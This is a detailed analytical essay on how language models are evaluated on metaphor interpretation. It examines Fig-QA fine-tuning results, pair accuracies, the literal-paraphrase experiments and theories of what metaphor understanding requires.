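Before fine-tuning, the GPT models in the Fig-QA study strongly favoured whichever answer was more probable by itself. The fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa can't have answered this way, because every Fig-QA answer is right for one metaphor in a pair and wrong for the other. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri argue that newer models succeed mostly because of surface features such as shared wording, but their results support this only weakly.

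### Choosing the likelier answer

Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities a GPT model assigned to the same answers after the metaphor and without it. They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
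| GPT-neo | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

An answer's general probability says nothing about whether it fits a particular metaphor, so a model that followed the metaphors closely should have a much lower correlation than 0.8. Fine-tuning brought all three models closer to this, and GPT-3 by far the most. (The fine-tuned GPT-3 must be one of the smaller versions, since Davinci was too expensive to fine-tune.)

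Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often relied solely on the probability of the answers. That can't be true of GPT-3 in general, because a model that ignored the metaphors would score 50% and GPT-3 Curie scored 65.35% before fine-tuning. A model with accuracy a must get both items right in at least 2a − 1 of the pairs. For Curie that is at least 30.7% of pairs, and in each of those the metaphor changed its choice. For GPT-2, which scored 53.93%, the minimum is only about 8%.

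As in the oak and plywood example, a model can respond to a metaphor and still choose the answer that is more probable in general. Liu and colleagues did not try the correction that Holtzman and colleagues proposed, which removes the effect of an answer's general probability. It could have shown how much the untuned models got from the metaphors.

Liu and colleagues also looked for features that made a question easier. Models were right more often when the correct answer was already the more probable one (a correlation of 0.18) and wrong more often when the metaphor was long (−0.15). Each effect accounts for only 2% or 3% of the variation in which questions a model got right. The paper does not name the model behind these two figures.

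### Why training on both answers might help

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on both right and wrong answers, which Liu and colleagues call contrastive training. This could give them an advantage over the GPT models, which were trained only on right answers.

GPT models are trained to assign a higher probability to every token of the text. In "The meteor was as bright as coal. The meteor was not bright at all", the second sentence repeats most of the words in the first. The model can improve a good deal by learning to repeat the topic, or by learning that the crowdworkers often used the phrase "at all". Only a few tokens depend on coal being dark. Each answer is correct once in every pair, so training makes both answers more probable.

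Contrastive training penalises the model by −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gives to the right answer out of the two. Suppose the model ignores the metaphor and gives the first answer a probability of *q* both times. That answer is right for one item and wrong for the other, so the average penalty for the pair is

−½ × [ log *q* + log(1 − *q*) ]

This is lowest when *q* is ½, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. The model can only get below that by responding to the words that differ between the two metaphors. It could memorise the training pairs, but that would not help it with new ones.

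The evidence that this explains the lead of BERT and RoBERTa is mixed. GPT-3's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.42 after training on correct answers alone, so ordinary fine-tuning can also teach a model to use the metaphor. The public *Fig-QA* code repository (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) includes an option for training GPT-2 and GPT-neo contrastively, with a note that it "did not work" for GPT models in the project. The repository gives no scores for these attempts, so either the idea or the researchers' implementation could have caused the failure.

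It is also unclear whether BERT and RoBERTa received both answers together. According to the paper, each input contained the metaphor and both answers, but according to the repository, the researchers used the WinoGrande code without modification. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the WinoGrande method as scoring each option separately, with the context and one option in each input. If the Fig-QA models worked that way, they never received both answers in the same input, and the answers were compared only through their scores during training. The argument about the penalty holds in either case.

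### Getting both halves of a pair right

*Back to Square One* also argues for scoring Winograd schemas in pairs, with credit only when both answers are correct. Liu and colleagues modelled Fig-QA on these common-sense problems. One schema asks what "it" refers to when a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and its twin changes "large" to "small". Elazar and colleagues argue that paired scoring reduces the reward for lucky guesses and simple word associations, though it doesn't help if both questions contain a spurious clue to the right answer. After fine-tuning on WinoGrande, RoBERTa answered 71.49% of the single WinoGrande questions correctly but only 58.45% of the pairs.

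Liu and colleagues report pair accuracies for Fig-QA in an appendix. The table lists them next to the item accuracies. For the fine-tuned models, it uses scores from the "L" training set. The third column gives the lowest pair accuracy possible for each item accuracy, 2a − 1, where a is the item accuracy as a fraction. The fourth gives the pair accuracy a model would have if its mistakes were independent, a². All figures in the table are percentages.

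| | Item accuracy | Lowest possible for pairs | If mistakes were independent | Reported for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.2 | 78.4 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 83.2 | 66.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3 Curie, before | 65.4 | 30.7 | 42.7 | 17.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie, fine-tuned | 79.0 | 58.1 | 62.5 | 50.0 |

The fine-tuned RoBERTa got both items right in four out of five pairs, compared with one in four for guessing and none for a model that ignored the metaphors. This is the clearest evidence that RoBERTa uses the metaphors.

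RoBERTa and BERT both had pair accuracies slightly above the level expected if their mistakes were independent. If RoBERTa still strongly favored the likelier answer, it would often choose that answer twice and get exactly one item right. Its mistakes would then be spread over as many pairs as possible, and its pair accuracy would be close to the minimum. But a difference of one or two points means little, because the pair accuracies come from a single training run and the item accuracies are averages of five. With the item accuracies from the larger training set, both models would fall just below the minimum.

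Curie's accuracy on single questions and its pair accuracy can't both be right if they come from the same predictions. Its pair accuracy is below the minimum that its single-question accuracy allows, by 13 points before fine-tuning and 8 points after. The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-neo have the same problem. Relying on a single run can't explain the gap before fine-tuning, because scoring a fixed model involves no training and should give the same result every time. Questions without a partner are an unlikely explanation, because they would have to make up at least 16% of the test questions and Curie would have to have answered all of them correctly.

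The code repository doesn't resolve this. It states only that the main accuracy counts single questions, even though the questions come in pairs.

A possible explanation is that Liu and colleagues mistakenly calculated the GPT models' pair accuracies from the backward task, in which a model chooses a metaphor to fit a given answer. Curie scored 58.46% on that task before fine-tuning and 74.83% after. The lowest pair accuracies possible with those scores are 16.9% and 49.7%, close to the reported 17.4% and 50.0%. Two close matches don't prove the mistake, but the GPT pair accuracies are best left out of any comparison with RoBERTa.

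Elazar and colleagues also ask whether a fine-tuned model learns the relevant facts from its fine-tuning examples. They think a training set should teach only the format of a task, because there are far too many common-sense facts for any training set to cover. Without fine-tuning, the models they tested did no better than chance on pairs of Winograd schemas, and fine-tuning took huge numbers of examples to produce small gains. They conclude that the models acquired much of their ability during fine-tuning.

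Fig-QA does not show this pattern. WinoGrande has 40,938 training questions, whereas RoBERTa needed at most 1,458 sentences to reach about 89% on Fig-QA.

### Mistakes by people and by GPT-3

If a model interpreted metaphors much as people do, it should find the same ones difficult. Of the 64 questions that the human volunteers got wrong, the fine-tuned Curie also got 13 (20%) wrong. Liu and colleagues describe this as little overlap. It is no more than chance would produce, since Curie got between 18% and 21% of all the test questions wrong, depending on the training set.

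However, the comparison is rough. Only one volunteer answered each question, so some of the 64 mistakes must have been slips rather than signs of a hard metaphor. The 20% figure also has a margin of error of about ten points because there were so few questions.

People tended to fail on rare words and unfamiliar cultural references, while Curie made many mistakes that no attentive person would make, such as taking "The ball is a big red sun" to mean that the ball is small.

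People and models both had trouble with what Liu and colleagues call sarcastic metaphors, such as "the girl was as bubbly as still water", which means that she was bland. The word "bubbly" suggests "vivacious", and a hasty reader may overlook "still water". The repository has similar examples, including a future as bright as ink and a concert as crowded as a mausoleum. Liu and colleagues do not report how many mistakes were of this kind.

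A model that follows the word "bubbly" takes a different shortcut from one that chooses the more likely answer, because it does use the sentence. However, it uses only the part that both metaphors in the pair share, so it still gives the same answer to both.

These examples also show that some of the questions require little of a model. Because the sentence about the future names the property, the model only has to know whether ink is bright. The topic hardly matters, since the same knowledge would be enough if the sentence were about a meteor or a smile.

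### Do surface features explain the scores of newer models?

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested seven open models on five datasets that require judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used two versions of each dataset, one with the original metaphors and one in which the language model Command R+ had rewritten the metaphorical sentences literally. If metaphors make inference harder, the models should do better on the literal version.

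The models mostly did worse. With the most detailed prompt, scores were higher on the metaphors in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, which had the best average. Edit distance is the number of character insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn the first sentence into the second, so a low number means the two are nearly identical. Length is the average number of tokens per sentence.

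| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphors | Accuracy, literal | Edit distance, metaphors | Edit distance, literal | Length, metaphors | Length, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.43 | 88.58 | 6.07 | 24.22 | 7.33 | 8.10 |
| IMPLI | 95.04 | 87.57 | 12.37 | 35.21 | 9.10 | 9.66 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.47 | 88.63 | 101.44 | 108.42 | 16.02 | 16.73 |
| FLUTE | 87.50 | 86.69 | 23.60 | 37.20 | 8.74 | 9.93 |
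| Fig-QA | 85.24 | 80.57 | 27.31 | 36.32 | 7.00 | 7.58 |

Figurative-NLI is the metaphor portion of the inference test by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Meta4XNLI consists of ordinary sentences from existing inference collections, and some of these sentences happen to contain metaphors. People wrote or adapted the other four sets to test figurative language, often by replacing a word or two.

In every dataset, the literal versions were longer and their wording overlapped less with the second sentence. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does, and that any apparent ability to understand metaphors comes from surface features, examples in the prompt and general linguistic knowledge.

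Their comparison between datasets does not support this explanation well. They give no correlation coefficients, but these can be calculated from the averages in the table. Across the five metaphorical versions, accuracy has a correlation of −0.25 with edit distance and 0.04 with length. With only five datasets, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest score, contrary to their explanation. Without Meta4XNLI, the correlation with edit distance becomes −0.97, but this uses only four datasets, and the choice to exclude one was made after seeing the results.

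Even a real correlation would not show that the models use overlap as a shortcut, because high overlap may just make the questions easier. In one Figurative-NLI item, the moon "winked" back at itself from a lake, and the second sentence replaces "winked" with either "reflected" or "absorbed". Everything else is identical, so the model has only one verb to compare. A model that accepted any sentence with similar wording would do well on true inferences and badly on false ones, so it could not reach 95% on a balanced test.

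Nobody checked all the literal paraphrases by hand, and some changed the meaning. Command R+ rewrote a sentence about a woman who was Chanel's "muse" for seven years to say that she worked as a model. The second sentence still called her Chanel's muse, so Qwen was right to reject it, but the scoring counted this as an error. In a Fig-QA item, "Her mind is a steel trap" became a statement that her mind is very sharp and that she has an excellent memory. Qwen's answer, that this did not imply remembering everything, however insignificant, was reasonable but also counted as an error.

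Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri point out that "sharp" is itself a metaphor, and they take leftover metaphors like this as a sign that language models can't tell metaphorical from literal wording. But "a sharp mind" is so conventional that many people would leave it in too.

On Fig-QA, Qwen got 193 items right with the metaphor and wrong with the literal paraphrase. Since its score fell by only 4.67 points with the paraphrases, or about 102 of the 2,188 items, about 91 items must have gone from wrong to right. That is more than a quarter of the roughly 323 mistakes it made on the metaphors. Some of these changes may be random, because the models' settings allowed some variation in their answers. But metaphor probably caused some of the mistakes, and faulty paraphrases may have hidden this in the overall score.

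The smaller models are the clearest counterexample. These are the Fig-QA scores of all seven, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Metaphors | Literal paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 70.93 | 78.20 |
| Mistral | 7 | 76.42 | 80.67 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 74.91 | 76.42 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 76.17 | 81.58 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 81.58 | 79.84 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 89.48 | 85.51 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 85.24 | 80.57 |

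All four small models did better on the paraphrases, although these were longer and had less overlap, so surface features can't explain the improvement. A more natural explanation is that Command R+ had already interpreted the metaphors for the small models. The three large models could interpret most of the metaphors themselves, so the paraphrases mainly added errors for them.

The paper's averages also overstate the difference between the two versions. For the larger Qwen, the reported averages are 92.11% for metaphors and 85.85% for paraphrases, a difference of 6.3 points, but the first leaves out Fig-QA and the second leaves out Meta4XNLI. With all five datasets included in both, the averages are 90.7% and 86.4%, a difference of 4.3 points.

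The amount of change in each dataset is better evidence for the effect of overlap. Accuracy fell most on IMPLI and Figurative-NLI, by about 7 points each, and these were also the two datasets whose edit distance rose most. But heavier rewriting gives Command R+ more chances to change the meaning, which could also explain the larger falls.

### Answering with part of the sentence hidden

A more direct test for shortcuts is to remove information that a model should need and see whether it still succeeds. Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023) did this for metaphor detection in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT to decide whether a marked expression was figurative, such as "dark" in "The latest developments move us closer to a dark age". They then trained it again with the expression hidden, and once more with only the expression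 shown.

The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for figurative and literal uses, on a scale of 0 to 100. On a balanced dataset, random guessing would score about 50, and always giving the same answer would score about 33.

| Dataset | Full sentence | Expression hidden | Expression alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun metaphors written for psychology experiments | 87.4 | 85.8 | 41.2 |
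| TroFi, newspaper sentences with selected verbs | 88.3 | 84.3 | 70.2 |
| PIE, idioms | 94.9 | 86.2 | 94.3 |
| MAGPIE, idioms | 94.8 | 81.2 | 91.1 |
| Amsterdam corpus, new sample | 85.4 | 75.9 | 63.3 |

On the psychology sentences, hiding the expression BERT had to classify lowered its score by less than two points. On the idioms, BERT did almost as well without the rest of the sentence, because many idioms in these collections are nearly always figurative or nearly always literal, and a model can learn the usual sense of each one. On two other idiom datasets, the full-sentence score fell from about 94 to between 75 and 77 when Boisson and colleagues allowed no idiom to appear in both the training and test sentences.

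They blame the way researchers build the datasets. When people write sentences for an experiment, or collect literal and figurative examples separately, the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with metaphor. For their own sample from the Amsterdam corpus, they chose literal examples that used the same words as the metaphors, where they could find them. Hiding the expression then lowered the score by about 9.5 points. Using natural text did not solve the problem by itself. In another version of the same corpus, BERT scored slightly higher with the expression alone (77.4) than with the whole sentence (75.5).

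A high score with part of the input missing shows that a shortcut exists, but a model given the full sentence may not use it. The rest of a sentence can also be a legitimate clue. A person might guess that the missing word in "closer to a ____ age" is figurative, and Boisson and colleagues suggest testing people in the same way.

Interpretation tests can have similar flaws. For example, RoBERTa could often answer the story questions from the continuations alone. Fig-QA rules out the simplest of these flaws by pairing items that become identical if the whole metaphor, or just its vehicle, is hidden.

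Pairing does not remove every shortcut, though. Elazar and colleagues took 273 Winograd schemas that experts had carefully written and deleted the two things the pronoun could refer to. This left fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which should be impossible to answer. The fine-tuned RoBERTa still got 60.7% of the questions and 40.4% of the pairs right, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. On WinoGrande, whose creators had used a program to filter out questions with such clues, the model got 53.1% and 31.1%.

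The equivalent test for Fig-QA would hide the beginning of each metaphor and leave the vehicle. One pair describes a mattress as being as comfortable as either a cloud or the rocks outside. A model might match the pleasant vehicle with the pleasant answer without considering mattresses. This would not work for every pair, such as one that compares a pilot's flying to a ballet dancer and to a modern dancer, with "restrained" and "creative" as the answers, because neither dancer is the more pleasant. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, so we don't know how many of RoBERTa's correct answers could have come from matching tone.

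## What do the scores show about understanding?

A model that scores high on these tests can usually pick or write the interpretation that people expect, but the score can't settle whether the model understands the metaphor, because researchers disagree about what understanding requires. On Fig-QA, fine-tuning seems mostly to have brought out knowledge the models already had. There is much less evidence that models reach their answers the way people do.

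### What people do with a metaphor

Psychologists and linguists have several accounts of how people interpret a sentence like "my lawyer is a shark", and each leads to different expectations for a system trained on text.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that people understand abstract things through bodily experience. Comșa and colleagues, who based MiQA on this theory, give the example "the economy is stumbling". A reader imagines a person stumbling and applies only some of that person's properties to the economy, concluding that it is unstable and might fall but not that it wears shoes. Language models have no bodies, and people may rarely write down what everyone knows from physical experience, so models should have particular trouble with metaphors drawn from it.

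The results don't show that models have particular trouble with metaphors based on physical experience. All the MiQA metaphors are of this kind, and GPT-3 Davinci scored within a point of people on them after five examples. The fine-tuned RoBERTa was also closer to people on Fig-QA's visual metaphors than on its cultural ones. Text apparently contains more information about physical experience than one might expect. These results don't refute Lakoff and Johnson, because their theory is about how people think, and a model could reach the same answer in another way.

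In Dedre Gentner's account, people interpret a metaphor by lining up two structures. For "an atom is a solar system", they match the electrons with the planets and the nucleus with the sun, because one thing orbits another in both. A model that relied only on word associations should fail when the meaning depends on such relations. Hu and colleagues tested something close to this by scrambling the words or sentences of their short stories. Their three best models still did reasonably well on most kinds of indirect language, but not on metaphors. For metaphors, then, the models were using more than the presence of certain words. It is unclear whether people would have the same difficulty, because nobody has given them the scrambled stories.

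Sam Glucksberg proposed that the vehicle names a category. "Shark" can mean the fish or the class of ruthless, predatory things of which the fish is a good example, and the sentence puts the lawyer in that class. A text-trained model should interpret "shark" easily, because writers have often used the word that way, but have more trouble with "plywood", which is not a standard example of anything weak. Gentner and Brian Bowdle later combined the two accounts, arguing that people interpret new metaphors by comparison and familiar ones by category. If they are right, Fig-QA and MiQA partly test different processes, which may be one reason models did better on MiQA's familiar metaphors.

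The philosopher Paul Grice argued that someone who hears a metaphor notices that the speaker can't mean it literally, then works out what the speaker wanted to convey. Robyn Carston argues that the hearer adjusts the meaning of a word like "shark" on the spot to make the remark relevant, without having to reject the literal meaning first. Both accounts require the hearer to reason about the speaker. A model that can't do this should have the most trouble when the meaning depends on the speaker's situation.

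Hu and colleagues found some support for this. Their models did worst on humour, irony and remarks that break the usual rules of conversation, such as changing the subject to avoid a question. When the researchers removed the stories, leaving only the remark and the question, accuracy fell most for irony and relatively little for metaphors, for both the models and 30 people. Interpreting a metaphor seems to depend more on general knowledge than on the particular occasion. Fig-QA has no speaker or situation, so its scores are poor evidence about the kind of understanding Grice and Carston describe.

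### Two explanations for the gain from fine-tuning

RoBERTa's 24-point gain on Fig-QA has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have brought out an ability RoBERTa had acquired in pretraining, or it may have given the model a narrow skill that works on Fig-QA and little else.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) discusses a similar problem in psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Infants expect objects to fall, since they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface. Their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge when they drop their toys. In other cases, removing an obstacle confirms that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words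 and short phrases but never the grammar.

If fine-tuning only brings out an ability RoBERTa already had, its score after training measures that ability better than its score before training. But fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the ability may come from the training itself. We need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The amount of training RoBERTa needs gives some evidence of whether it could already interpret figurative language before fine-tuning. If it could, a few examples should produce most of the gain, but if it was learning the ability from the examples, its score should keep rising as they cover more vehicles. On Fig-QA, at most 1,458 sentences produced nearly all of the gain, and the rest of the training set added about one point. This favours an existing ability, although a model can also learn a simple shortcut from a few examples.

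Testing on new expressions can show whether a model has only memorised answers. In an extreme case, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the language model BART scored 76% on a general-knowledge test when it had seen the material in training, but below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. There was no comparable drop with figurative language, where RoBERTa scored about 80% on story passages whose idioms and similes were all new to it.

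A general ability should also carry over to tests that other people wrote in other formats. The closest evidence comes from Kabra and colleagues, who fine-tuned a multilingual model on English Fig-QA questions and found that it did nearly as well on Indonesian ones, but these had the same format. A better test would be to take the RoBERTa model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on Fig-QA and give it the metaphors from IMPLI or MiQA with no further training.

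Answer-only controls show how much a model could have improved on guessing by using the answer choices alone, without interpreting anything. Declerck and colleagues report that several inference datasets let models do this, often because crowdworkers used negative words when they wrote false sentences. The story benchmark has the same flaw, and about half of RoBERTa's improvement over guessing there could have come from the continuations alone. Fig-QA rules this out by using each answer twice, once as the right answer and once as the wrong one.

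On balance, the evidence from Fig-QA suggests that the ability existed before fine-tuning, though RoBERTa may still have learned to match the tone of the vehicle with the tone of the answer. Results from larger models also support this. *PUB*, a January 2024 benchmark of implied meaning, compared models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning helped the smaller models, but the advantage shrank with size until tuned and untuned models were comparable. If a large model can do as well without tuning, tuning can't be the only source of the ability. For small models, either explanation remains possible.

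Both explanations could be partly true. RoBERTa could have learned during pretraining that plywood is weak, and learned during fine-tuning to use such facts only when choosing between two short sentences.

### Can a system learn meaning from text?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it has. By form they mean anything observable in language, such as sounds or marks on a page. Meaning connects forms with something outside language:

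M ⊆ E × I

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey or achieve. *M* contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which the expression *e* can evoke the intent *i*. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. Ordinary training text contains only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't teach a model to connect them with intents.

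"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. It illustrates this with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which seems meaningful to her only because she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

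Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Present-day chatbots give sensible answers to questions like this, so the story is no longer a good guide to what a language model will write. Chatbots aren't a strict test of the argument, since companies also train them on human ratings and often on images. But the largest PaLM model scored close to people on MiQA without instruction tuning.

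The argument doesn't depend on how well models perform. Choosing between "she was committed" and "she was uncommitted" relates one form to another, so by this definition no Fig-QA score could show understanding. For the same reason, the argument can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better than GPT-2 on such tests.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that text has too little information about intents. Hu and colleagues note that writers often describe what happens after a remark. For example, a character may close a window after hearing "It's cold in here", which is good evidence of what the speaker wanted. Such descriptions are still only words, but experiments are needed to find out whether a model can learn intents from many of them.

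One result from Ichien and colleagues comes close to testing for intents directly. They asked the poets behind seven of the eight poems that GPT-4 interpreted whether its interpretations were accurate, and the poets judged all seven highly accurate. Two of the three poets did not know that a program was involved, and the third was one of the researchers. Bender and Koller could reply that the poets supplied the meaning themselves, as the islander did. But the poets were checking for a particular meaning, and a reply as vague as "great job" would not have satisfied them.

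### Do the results show a real ability?

Comșa and colleagues conclude that the largest models have a "true ability" to reason with conventional metaphors, partly because PaLM scored near chance on control prompts. Those scores show that PaLM used the statement in the question, but it could still have ruled out many of the literal answers without interpreting the metaphor. Comșa and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate detecting a metaphor from reasoning about it, and they leave new metaphors to later work.

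Ichien and colleagues have a stronger case for a real ability, because GPT-4 wrote its own interpretations and many of the metaphors were unfamiliar. But they write that GPT-4's answers do not establish that it thinks as people do, and that the question is hard to study because OpenAI keeps the model's training data and internal workings secret. They also distinguish interpreting a new metaphor from inventing one, and found no evidence that GPT-4 could invent one.

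Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri reach the opposite conclusion. Their evidence that surface features explain the models' success is thin. The other two causes they name, examples in the prompt and linguistic knowledge, are compatible with understanding. People also need linguistic knowledge to interpret a metaphor, and an example may only show what kind of answer the researchers want.

Showing convincingly that the models lack a real ability would require questions whose surface features suggest the wrong answer. The metaphor questions in IMPLI partly do this, because their false sentences keep much of the original wording, and the larger Qwen model scored 95% on them. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri object more convincingly that most of these datasets swap a word or two in a short sentence, so the scores are weak evidence about metaphors in ordinary writing.

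Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a 2022 survey in which 480 language researchers said whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". About 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the answers don't show how many researchers thought existing models understood anything.

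Mitchell and Krakauer hold that human understanding rests on concepts, compact mental models of what causes what that people use to predict, explain and work out what would have happened in other circumstances. Statistical patterns can sometimes produce the same answers without such concepts. In one test, BERT was given an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, which mentioned a person who stole a car at 17, and had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT came close to the human score on such questions. Other researchers then found that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they changed the questions to prevent this, BERT did no better than guessing.

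Fig-QA's pairs prevent this shortcut from the start, but Mitchell and Krakauer worry more broadly that the largest models could pass any test by using patterns too subtle for people to notice. This is possible, but it applies equally to every test, so it doesn't help anyone decide which results to trust. As *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out, their survey also offers neither a definition of understanding nor a method of evaluating it. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest instead that machines may have a form of understanding different from ours, and ask whether it would still make sense to call a pattern spurious if it worked as well as a concept.

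### How fair is the comparison with people?

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. On Fig-QA, Liu and colleagues compared a model trained on many similar questions with volunteers who had seen none. The comparison would be fairer if the volunteers saw some solved examples first.

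Other benchmarks have let people practise before testing them. Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The best systems beat people at six of them. For six of the ten tasks, crowdworkers practised on 30 examples each, and only those who scored at or above the median took the real test. We don't know how much practice would help people with metaphors. They could gain at most 5.6 points on Fig-QA, but the fine-tuned RoBERTa was only about four points behind them.

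Declerck and colleagues also found more basic faults in SuperGLUE's human scores:

- People usually answered only part of the test. On one set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100, or about 3% of those the systems answered.
- Some scores are averages for individuals and others are majority votes, which tend to be higher.
- On one reading test, the workers earned about $3.60 an hour, which may not have encouraged careful work.
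- Some official answers are wrong. In a question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" counts as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect.

Fig-QA avoids the first of these faults because its volunteers together answered the whole test. Declerck and colleagues also recommend publishing every person's answers, but with only one human answer per question, this would not show where people reasonably disagree. The human samples for MiQA and the story questions are small too.

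Having only two options causes another problem, because some metaphors have more than one valid reading. Suppose that a share *u* of the questions have two defensible answers, and that people split evenly on those and get everything else right. Their expected score is then

1 − *u*/2

If all the volunteers' mistakes came from ambiguous questions, their score of 94.42% would mean that about 11% of the questions were ambiguous. The true share is probably lower, because some mistakes were slips. But a fine-tuned model could beat people on any ambiguous questions by learning which reading the crowdworkers usually had in mind, without necessarily being better at interpreting metaphors.

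Test conditions can also put models at a disadvantage. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's extra demands can hide what a model can do. GPT-3's low scores on Fig-QA may be an example, because the scoring rule favoured likely answers. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability in 2023, but that without fairer tests, nobody could claim that people were still better either.

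### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Two readers can get the same score by different methods, so it helps to compare their mistakes. Hu and colleagues wrote several kinds of wrong answer for each question. In one question, a father whose children are fighting in the back of the car says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The options include the correct reading (he doesn't want to listen to them), a literal one (he enjoys the fighting), and one linked to the remark only by association (the air conditioning is pleasant).

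When people were wrong, they usually chose the literal answer. Of the seven models, text-davinci-002 came closest to this pattern, though it chose the literal answer more often than people did. Two weaker models chose the literal answer more often than the correct one, and another two, including GPT-2, chose more or less at random. This suggests that as models improve, they learn the literal meaning before the implied one. But these models differed in training as well as size.

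The questions that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the larger models, most clearly for metaphors, irony, indirect requests and broken rules of conversation. Each type had only 20 to 40 questions, so a correlation has to be above roughly 0.3 to 0.45 to be statistically significant. The correlation could also arise because some questions have obviously silly wrong answers, which makes them easy for both people and models, even if they use different methods.

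Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' success but can't tell from their data which is right. The models may have no representation of what other people think and want, and answer from patterns in the wording. In that case, people might sometimes do the same. Or the models may have developed a rough representation of mental states during training, because it helps predict what characters in a text will say and do.

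### When ratings agree but patterns differ

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of sentences instead of marking answers right or wrong. They collected 240 sentences, 40 in each of six categories: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Half the sentences in each category were altered to remove the relevant feature, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". American students and several models rated each sentence from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental it was.

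The researchers measured agreement in two ways. The simpler one averages the ratings for each category and correlates the models' averages with the students'. The other, representational similarity analysis, treats a sentence's 40 ratings as its position in a space and measures how far apart two sentences *s* and *t* are:

d(s, t) = √( (r₁(s) − r₁(t))² + … + (r₄₀(s) − r₄₀(t))² )

Here r₁(s) is the rating of sentence *s* on the first question. The analysis then checks whether pairs that are close for people are also close for the model. The two measures can disagree. For example, if people rate three idioms 2, 2 and 8 for sadness and a model rates them 2, 8 and 2, both average 4, but the first idiom is closest to the second in the human ratings and to the third in the model's.

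The table shows the overall correlations with the students. The revised prompt also included instructions to stay within the scale and justify each rating in a sentence.

| Model | Average ratings, original prompt | Average ratings, revised prompt | Distances, original prompt | Distances, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
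| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The correlations were lower for distances than for average ratings in all but one case. Idioms and slang were among the weakest categories, while the models generally did better on conventional and emotional sentences. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from different representations of language. They also compared three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement with size.

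But the distances come entirely from the ratings, and the researchers did not examine anything inside the models. The study therefore shows that people and models rate individual sentences differently, but not whether the representations behind those ratings differ.

Some of the difference may also be noise. Averaging over a category cancels out many accidental differences between ratings, which remain when single sentences are compared. About 28 students rated each sentence, so their average is fairly stable, whereas each model apparently gave one rating per question. Averaging over students also pulls ratings towards the middle of the scale. This could explain why the sentences were closer together in the students' ratings than in the models', a result that Bollepally and colleagues interpret as tighter organisation of meaning.

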